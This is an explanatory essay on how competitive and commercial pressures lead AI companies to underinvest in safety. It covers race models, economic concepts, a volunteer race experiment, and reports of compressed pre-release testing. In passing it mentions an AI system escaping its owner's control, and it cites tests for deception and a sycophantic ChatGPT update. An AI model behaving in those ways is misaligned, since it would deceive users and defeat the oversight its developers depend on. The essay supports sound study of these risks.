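# Commercial incentives that work against safety at AI companies

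## The claim and the ideas behind it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sell access to their models and raise very large sums from investors to build better ones. They also do safety work meant to stop AI systems from causing harm: testing, alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend), safeguards, security and monitoring. Critics of the industry argue that commercial pressure leads these companies to do too little safety work. In the strong version of this argument, even a company full of people who sincerely value safety, including its chief executive, can underinvest in it, because rivals take advantage of any delay and investors, recruits and audiences reward other things.

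Senior people at the companies now describe their own position in much these terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. They acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, OpenAI released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra. Days later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum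 speed for much longer".

### Structure and recklessness

Critics call the problem structural, a term from social science. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, complained that most discussion of AI risk considered only the last step in the causal chain, either a person misusing a system or a system malfunctioning. They proposed looking further back, at the competitive setting in which people make their choices. Their test is whether the level of risk would have changed much if one actor had behaved differently. If not, the cause is structural. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off. By this reasoning, if one AI company had a more cautious chief executive, the main effect would be to send customers to its competitors.

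Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned off emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, and so might a workplace where a jerky demonstration did not threaten anyone's job.

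Accusing a company of recklessness is different from claiming that its incentives work against safety. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish race dynamics from what they call indifference, where a company knows its product does harm and carries on. Their examples include Ford, which discovered that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in rear-end collisions, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and went ahead with production. A reckless company needs new managers or a heavy penalty. If the structural account is right, new managers at one company change little, and someone has to change the incentives for all of them.

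The distinction is not always clear in practice, since competition is one reason a company might release a product it knows to be risky. Some people also distrust the word "structural". The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, said the word suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was blunter after the July 2026 letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported his remark along with the suspicion that big companies ask for safety rules to keep smaller ones out. Sinofsky has a point about responsibility, since competitive pressure can explain a decision without excusing it. But he does not address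 the structural account's main question, which is what happens to the overall risk if one company stops and the others carry on.

### Three channels and an opposing claim

The pressure is supposed to reach companies through three channels. The first is speed: customers and investors reward whoever releases first, so time spent on testing seems to put a company behind. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. The second is talent. Companies compete for researchers who can make models more capable, and pay, prestige and computing power tend to go to people with that skill. The third is narrative, meaning both the public's taste for confident claims and companies' control over what outsiders learn. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling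 for whistle-blower protections* reported that current and former employees of the two companies had complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

There is a respectable economic case against this claim. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets it out fairly before arguing that it may not be enough for AI. Customers who know how safe a product is will refuse a dangerous one or pay less for it. An unsafe release also damages the seller's reputation and invites lawsuits and tighter regulation. A company that expects to be in business for a long time will therefore bear the cost of unsafe products itself, and will take that cost into account when it decides how much to spend on prevention. On this view, even a company that cares only about profit does a good deal of safety work.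 Defenders of the industry can also point to decisions that look expensive. For example, OpenAI ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026).

The economists' argument works only if buyers can judge the product, and few buyers can judge a large neural network, whose own developers struggle to explain its decisions. It also applies only to harms that affect the seller in some way.

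### Four ideas from economics

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision causes it. Askell and her colleagues give car brakes as an example. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the people at risk included pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in how much Volkswagen's buyers were willing to pay for good brakes. Manufacturers tend to spend too little on preventing this kind of harm unless the law makes them pay for the damage. An AI model that helps someone make fake intimate images of a stranger creates the same kind of externality.

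A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they paid for it. If one household buys a lamp for a dark lane, all its neighbours can use the light, so each household has a reason to wait for another to buy it. Safety research is similar when a company publishes it, because the company pays for the researchers and computing time while its competitors can copy the method for free. Grey and Segerie expect this to lead to less safety research than everyone would like, though a company does benefit if the method also improves its own product.

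In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, suppose two shopkeepers on the same street would both like Sundays off. Each shop earns 100 a week, each owner values a free Sunday at 10, and a shop that opens alone on Sunday takes 20 in trade from the other.

| | The other shop closes | The other shop opens |
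|---|---|---|
| You close | 110 | 90 |
| You open | 120 | 100 |

Opening pays better in both columns, so both shops open and each gets 100, when both could have had 110 by staying closed. A law that closes all shops on Sundays would make both owners better off. Axios applied the same reasoning to AI companies, with slowing down in place of closing. The result depends on how much trade a shop takes from the other by opening alone. If it took only 5, staying closed would pay better in both columns and there would be no dilemma. Much of the dispute about AI is over the equivalent number, the value of being ahead.

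Not every such trap is bad for the public. Companies in a price war would all prefer higher prices, but their customers benefit because the companies cannot agree to raise them. Antitrust law exists partly to stop such agreements, which makes cooperation on safety legally awkward. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI, in a complaint based on the companies' public statements.

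Inside a company, it matters which work is measured. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they answer will get short calls, and perhaps unhappy callers, because nobody counts whether the problem was solved. At an AI company, a release date and a test score are easy to see, but an accident that safety staff prevented leaves no trace. The Uber engineers faced a version of this, since their chief executive could notice a jerky ride but not a disabled brake until it was too late.

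### Who the developers are and what safety work involves

A frontier developer builds models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In the United States, the companies usually listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are close enough behind that American executives cite them as a reason not to slow down.

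Safety work at such a company continues throughout a model's life. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the main techniques. Before training, staff can remove dangerous material from the data. During training, they reward the model for answers that people judge helpful and harmless, and they practise attacks on it so that it learns to resist them. Before release, testers check whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. After release, the company uses filters to screen requests and answers, and monitors for users with bad intentions. Most of these measures have drawbacks. Filters use extra computing power, tests take time, and strong safeguards can make a model less useful to honest customers.

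Many developers also have a safety framework, a written policy on which risks the company measures and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's has two levels, "High" and "Critical". At "Critical", the company is supposed to halt further development until its safeguards and security meet a set standard. A company that halts could fall behind competitors building the same thing.

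### How the argument developed

As early as 2018, OpenAI worried in its charter about a late-stage race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) "without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

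It was an unusual promise for any organisation to make, and a loose one, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and left the details to later agreements. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, together with a cap on investors' returns, as a way of keeping the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. The statement of principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026, *Our principles*, has no such clause. In it, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be so, but the charter, including the clause, was still on the company's website in June 2026.

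The economic argument is older than the charter. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) modelled AI developers who cut safety to win a race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI in 2019, combined that point with the ordinary economics of product safety. They call development responsible when the risk of harm is at a level most people would consider tolerable and the evidence for that estimate is good enough. Such development takes money and time that could have gone into building faster. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that trims its safety work improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to trim as well. They end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, with riskier systems than any of them wanted. This is a collective action problem, because all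 would gain from cooperating but each expects to gain more by not doing so.

They describe their analysis as one of "more pessimistic scenarios" and concede that being first may bring no advantage in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They assume that companies are driven only by profit, though they say they don't believe this. They also ask why drug companies, which are under just as much time pressure, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers have made safety failures expensive enough to keep safety standards higher in that industry. For AI they look to cooperation, which they think is more likely when companies trust one another, when all of them gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if nobody does, and when cheating brings little gain and being cheated does little harm. Companies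 could cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

The argument also appears in the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, produced with the help of more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Under the heading of market failures, Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. They add that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The passage summarises other people's research and contains no new measurements. Bengio and colleagues also concede that there is limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

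### What would count as evidence

People on both sides of this argument cite very different kinds of evidence. One kind is testimony, such as a resignation. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports on a departure from Anthropic and on researchers who think safety is lagging. It shows what some well-placed people believe but not how many of their colleagues disagree, and contented employees seldom make the news.

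A policy text is evidence of what a company is willing to promise in public. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. The edit fits the critics' story, but it doesn't show whether the company ran fewer tests the next month. Reassuring policy texts don't show what a company does in practice either.

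Headcounts are a closer measure of how companies behave, because salaries cost money. Yet a large safety team may have little computing power and no authority to delay a release. Much of the work is also hard to classify, since training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A controlled experiment can isolate a cause, which none of these measures can. Researchers can put some volunteers in a race and others not, and compare how many risks each group takes. But volunteers playing for small stakes may not behave like the board of an AI company.

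Surveys of experts are weaker evidence than they look. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the panel gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The researchers say that these figures summarise the specialists' beliefs.

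Any claim that companies do too little also needs a standard to compare them with. One option is the company's own written framework. Another is a grade from outsiders, which can vary widely by subject. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, gave Anthropic an A- for sharing information and a D for its plans to manage extreme risks in its summer 2025 safety index, which Grey and Segerie reproduce. No company scored higher than a D on those plans. Economists would prefer the level of safety that is best for society as a whole, but nobody knows how to calculate that for a technology this new. Askell and her colleagues offer one more standard, the level a company would choose for itself if it had no rivals. This fits the structural claim best, but it is awkward to apply because every frontier developer has rivals.

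## Why racing firms choose speed over safety

A race model is a mathematical game in which developers choose between speed and safety while competing to be first. An economist can change the prize, the danger or the number of rivals, or remove the rivals entirely, and work out how much safety work a company would do. The model can help identify what must be true for a race to make sensible people careless, but it is not evidence that real companies behave this way.

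### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes a very simple model of the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it does, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e is that team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

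Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it can then expect about s − Δ. Cutting pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore cannot keep its safety above Δ/e. If it tries, the follower gets ahead by choosing less safety, and the leader reduces its own safety to retake the lead. Both keep reducing safety until the follower has nothing more to gain, which happens when the leader's safety is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

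With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.6 and the risk drops to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the risk is zero. The leader would have won anyway, so cutting corners changes only the risk.

The formula is slightly optimistic. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, there is an equilibrium at every level of the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6. The formula gives the safest one, 0.6, which two teams reach if they start out careful and reduce safety little by little. Teams that start out careless could get stuck at a lower level.

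### More rivals and more information

In the full model, capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by skimping on safety. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ set at 2, so the range of capabilities is twice the boost a team gets from dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
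|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two throughout the table. When all teams know each other's capabilities, this is because the best two of five tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. At higher values of µ, extra teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

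Risk also rises when teams know where they stand in the race, which surprised the three researchers. A team that doesn't know its position will probably gain nothing from a small cut in safety, and the cut would make its winning more dangerous. But a team that knows its rival is only slightly ahead can see exactly how small a cut would win the race.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that adding competitors increases the danger. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When more firms share the same total resources, they shift towards speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end badly.

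When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. As a made-up example, suppose AGI has a 40% chance of earning the winner 100 and a 60% chance of a disaster that costs every firm 100. The expected value of winning is then 40 − 60 = −20. A firm that stays out while a rival builds the same system can expect −60, because the disaster would still hit it. If it enters and wins half the time, its expected value rises to −40. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that since firms suffer a catastrophe either way, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

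The same article applies this to executives who warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on it. A common limit would relieve the pressure on all of them, so a company could want one for selfish reasons. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are only a few firms, it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, it makes the outcome less safe. A government that restricts computing power would therefore need to know whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold.

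### When rivals can answer each other

AI companies adjust their safety levels in response to their rivals. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can change speed at any moment and react to each other. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm can race, by developing at top speed, or pace, by keeping level with safety knowledge.

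Pacing costs a firm more when its rival races. If both firms pace, each gives up some growth in profits but neither loses ground. If only one paces, it gives up that growth and also falls behind. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the hazard, the rate at which racing would bring on a disaster. If the hazard is lower than the cost of pacing together, the firms race and cannot sustain an agreement to pace. If the hazard is higher than the cost of pacing alone, a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. If the hazard is between the two costs, both racing and pacing are stable.

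In one of their examples, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This trap is milder than the shopkeepers', because each firm would prefer to pace if it could count on the other to do the same, whereas each shopkeeper gained by opening on Sunday whatever the other did.

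A firm can count on its rival's restraint only if it would notice a breach in time. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay hidden for a fixed period before release. A firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead before its rival finds out, and it keeps much of that lead even if the rival responds by racing. At low hazards, pacing fails however short the hidden period is. At moderate hazards, it survives only if the period is short enough, and at high hazards it can last however long the period is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the period by letting an outside evaluator track their internal work, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

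Information makes the race safer here but more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*. When teams move only once, knowing a rival's position helps them undercut it on safety, but when they can respond to each other, that knowledge deters cheating. AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so their situation is closer to the second case, at least until one of them thinks the race is nearly over.

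These results depend heavily on the assumptions that neither firm can speed up safety knowledge by spending more on it and that both know how large the hazard is. But people in the industry disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. A firm that thinks the hazard is high may hold back while a rival that thinks it is low sees no reason to.

Competition can also make a firm wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. A release shows everyone whether the technology is safe, so each firm has a reason to let the other go first and learn from the result. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. At still higher risk, neither would release early even if they were working together.

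Two competing firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar or when coming first brings a bigger advantage. That advantage could come from users' data, from using a strong model to help build the next one, or from customers who find it a nuisance to switch. All this assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but much less so for a system that has escaped its owner's control.

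### How much speed the race adds

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much faster companies move when they race. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to use for capability work. If they race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits capability work at all three, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The rule is chosen to be best for the three companies as a group, without counting harm to anyone else.

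Gan assumed much of this. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability work, and calculated how much the market would have to reward arriving early for them to choose that share. On his numbers, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the main commercial prize, instead of one in three. The model can therefore confirm only that a common rule would make a large difference if companies raced at this speed, not that they would do so.

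Taking 69 months is not practical either, because the companies would have to cut capability work to 0.06% of their computing power, which is close to stopping. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

A company that delays by a month waits longer for its money, which Gan puts at a cost of 0.25%, and gives its rivals a better chance at the prize, which costs it another 2.5%. By slowing down alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three companies would remove by slowing down together. Delaying is therefore worthwhile for a single company only if a month's delay by all three would cut the accumulated hazard by three times its total cost of 2.75%, or about 8.3%. For the three as a group, a cut of 0.25% is enough, because one of them gets the prize whatever happens.

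Racing companies choose speed over safety because they are competing for a prize and because the hazard is shared, which leads each company to ignore how its caution benefits the others. Together, these two forces raise the chance of catastrophe from 6% under the common rule to 75%. How much of that gap each one explains depends on which Gan removes first. If he first makes the prize independent of speed, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest explains 91% of the gap. If he first makes each company count all the danger its own work adds, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. Neither order is the right one, because the two forces multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap.

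That average falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, which makes the shared hazard the larger part. If the chance is below about 12%, or the period lasts less than about 13 months, no reward for being early would lead companies to choose the assumed 50% share. Gan notes that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though he argues that the risk from a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates. The claim that the contest matters more than the shared hazard therefore holds best for people who already think the danger is very high.

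With the market's reward for speed unchanged, having more companies shortens the race and makes catastrophe more likely. Two companies take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance.

### Restraint, publication and audits

In Gan's model, one careful company achieves very little on its own. If one of the three cuts its capability work to the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The other two are still competing with each other, and each still counts only part of the danger it creates.

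UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one firm can convince its rivals that it has committed to a slower, safer course, they should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals respond to a small show of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would be worth without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. His main example is exactly on the borderline, so a small step by one company has almost no effect on the others. Nobody knows which side the real industry is on, so it is hard to predict how rivals would respond to one company's restraint.

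Publication works much better in the model. If every company published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would move all of them forward together, and each company would weigh the whole danger its work created against the benefit of arriving sooner. Gan finds that the companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

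Publishing slows the race here, although it usually speeds up research, because a company gains no advantage over its rivals by making a discovery. This works only if companies publish everything immediately. A company that publishes late or keeps some findings private regains its head start, and foreign competitors can read whatever it publishes. Publishing also shares the findings themselves, not just how capable a company is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race became more dangerous when teams could see each other's strength but could not copy it.

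Audits that check safety without limiting speed do not slow the race. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, which has audits but no speed limit. In his model, companies normally spend 5% of their computing power on safety work. If an outside rule raised this to 25%, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would also raise their capability work from 50% to 75%, because better safety makes speed less dangerous. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. If audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. The model does not cover how well auditors do their job, so it cannot show whether a good audit could stop a particular dangerous release.

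### A race with volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired volunteers online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

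A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

The main analysis covers 338 participants. Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that people would play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so people did respond to risk when the difference was large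 enough.

The payoffs may explain why a maximum risk of 90% deterred so few people. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player needs only one Unsafe choice to win. That choice carries a 10% risk of losing everything but raises the expected payoff from 59 units to about 99.

After the two hypotheses had failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. These findings are exploratory and deserve less trust, because the researchers had not committed to testing them beforehand. The clearest is that people followed their rivals. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Part of this could reflect pairs in which both players liked to take risks. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly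 missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the main analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, the effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to play it again.

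The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival and competed for the same prize. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the race models concern disasters that harm everyone.

### Does safety cost speed?

Most of this work assumes that being careful slows a developer down. Three papers build in this assumption without testing it. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have firms divide the same resources between speed and safety, and Fernández Domingos and Han make an Unsafe step 50% longer than a Safe one.

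Other writers state as fact that safety slows development. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), developing AGI without regard for its safety is "faster and easier" than developing it safely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes safety as an "alignment tax" on computing power and time, and cites AI labs that shut down their safety teams as evidence that companies are trying to avoid this tax. The closures suggest that managers thought they could do without the teams' work, but they don't show that the companies got any faster.

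But some safety work, such as training on human feedback, also makes a model easier to sell. To include this in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, let b be the amount that each unit of safety adds to a team's score by making its product more attractive. Each unit of safety then lowers the team's score by 1 − b instead of 1. To overtake the leader, the follower must cut its safety to Δ/(1 − b) below the leader's, and the same steps as before give the leader a safety level of Δ/(e(1 − b)), again capped at 1.

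With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 70% when safety does nothing for the product (b = 0). The risk falls to 40% if b is 0.5, and to zero if b is 0.7. If b is more than 1, the safer product is more likely to win, so both teams choose full safety. The result therefore depends on b, which nobody in this literature has measured.

That number probably differs between kinds of safety work. It should be high for training a model to do what its user asks. It is probably close to zero for testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, since ordinary customers would never notice the difference. It may be negative for a filter that sometimes refuses harmless requests. If so, a race would push companies towards the safety work that helps sell their products and away from the rest, and a company could spend more on safety in total while neglecting the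 worst dangers.

The results of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh depend much less on this assumption. In their models, the danger comes from speed, because capabilities grow before anyone has learned how to control them. A company could build excellent safeguards that its customers value and still be going too fast. In Gan's model, better safety research even leads companies to speed up. To slow this kind of race, customers would have to reward a company for holding back its next AI model, which is hard to expect of people who only have to choose the better of two already on sale.

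## How release deadlines shorten safety testing

A real company can reduce safety by spending fewer days testing an AI model before it goes on sale, much as a company in a race model does by picking a lower number for safety. Testing comes near the end of development, so if training runs a week late and the launch date doesn't move, the testers are likely to have a week less to test.

### From training to launch

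OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. Staff ran large sets of standard questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests covered malicious requests and sensitive subjects such as suicide. If a model might be at the frontier, OpenAI also tested it for dangerous abilities, and people inside and outside the company attacked it to find weaknesses. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and staff compared their reactions with reactions to the old one.

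A bad result on OpenAI's main safety tests could block a launch, but the company used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things with confidence) mostly to track progress.

Outside evaluators usually join late. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three jobs for them: running their own tests on early versions of a model, reviewing the company's methods, and having specialists try the model on realistic tasks. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the company's tests for worst-case misuse, and OpenAI changed the tests in response. But the company decides when to launch, and evaluators cannot delay it.

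The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The White House has a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but it kept the text secret. A freedom of information request produced 132 pages but very little information (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Large developers had read the rules by then, but most open-source developers had not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework sets a minimum time for testing.

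Testers have little time with the final version of a model because it keeps changing until shortly before launch. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, said that the model version, its settings and the grading method are typically all still changing in the final days. Forlini (2026) quoted him in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. A company with a fixed release date can give testers an earlier version, known as a checkpoint, for several weeks, or a nearly final version for a few days. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version is no longer a good guide to the one customers get.

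Astra's launch in September 2026 shows that a model's reported test results can still be changing on release day. OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2%, changed it to 2% when it republished the announcement that afternoon, and later went back to 4.2%. A spokesperson told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and test run. That could explain the change, but the lower rate appeared on the afternoon when most people were reading about the model. These figures were for an announcement, so they don't show that OpenAI skipped a safety test.

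### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The best-known evidence that testing has become shorter is a Financial Times report of April 2025, summarised in TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Eight people, some from OpenAI and some from outside organisations, told the newspaper that they now had "just days" to test new models. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 and had discovered some of its worrying abilities only after two months. Some had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One of them said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

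OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models (training them further on specialised data) to see whether someone could adapt them for purposes such as making biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model. A former technical employee also criticised testing checkpoints instead of the model that customers would use.

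OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said there was no agreed standard for tests such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. The claim about checkpoints may have been true of o3, but it isn't true of every model. In May 2026, *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* described a substantial gap in ability between the final version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the early version that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had first tested.

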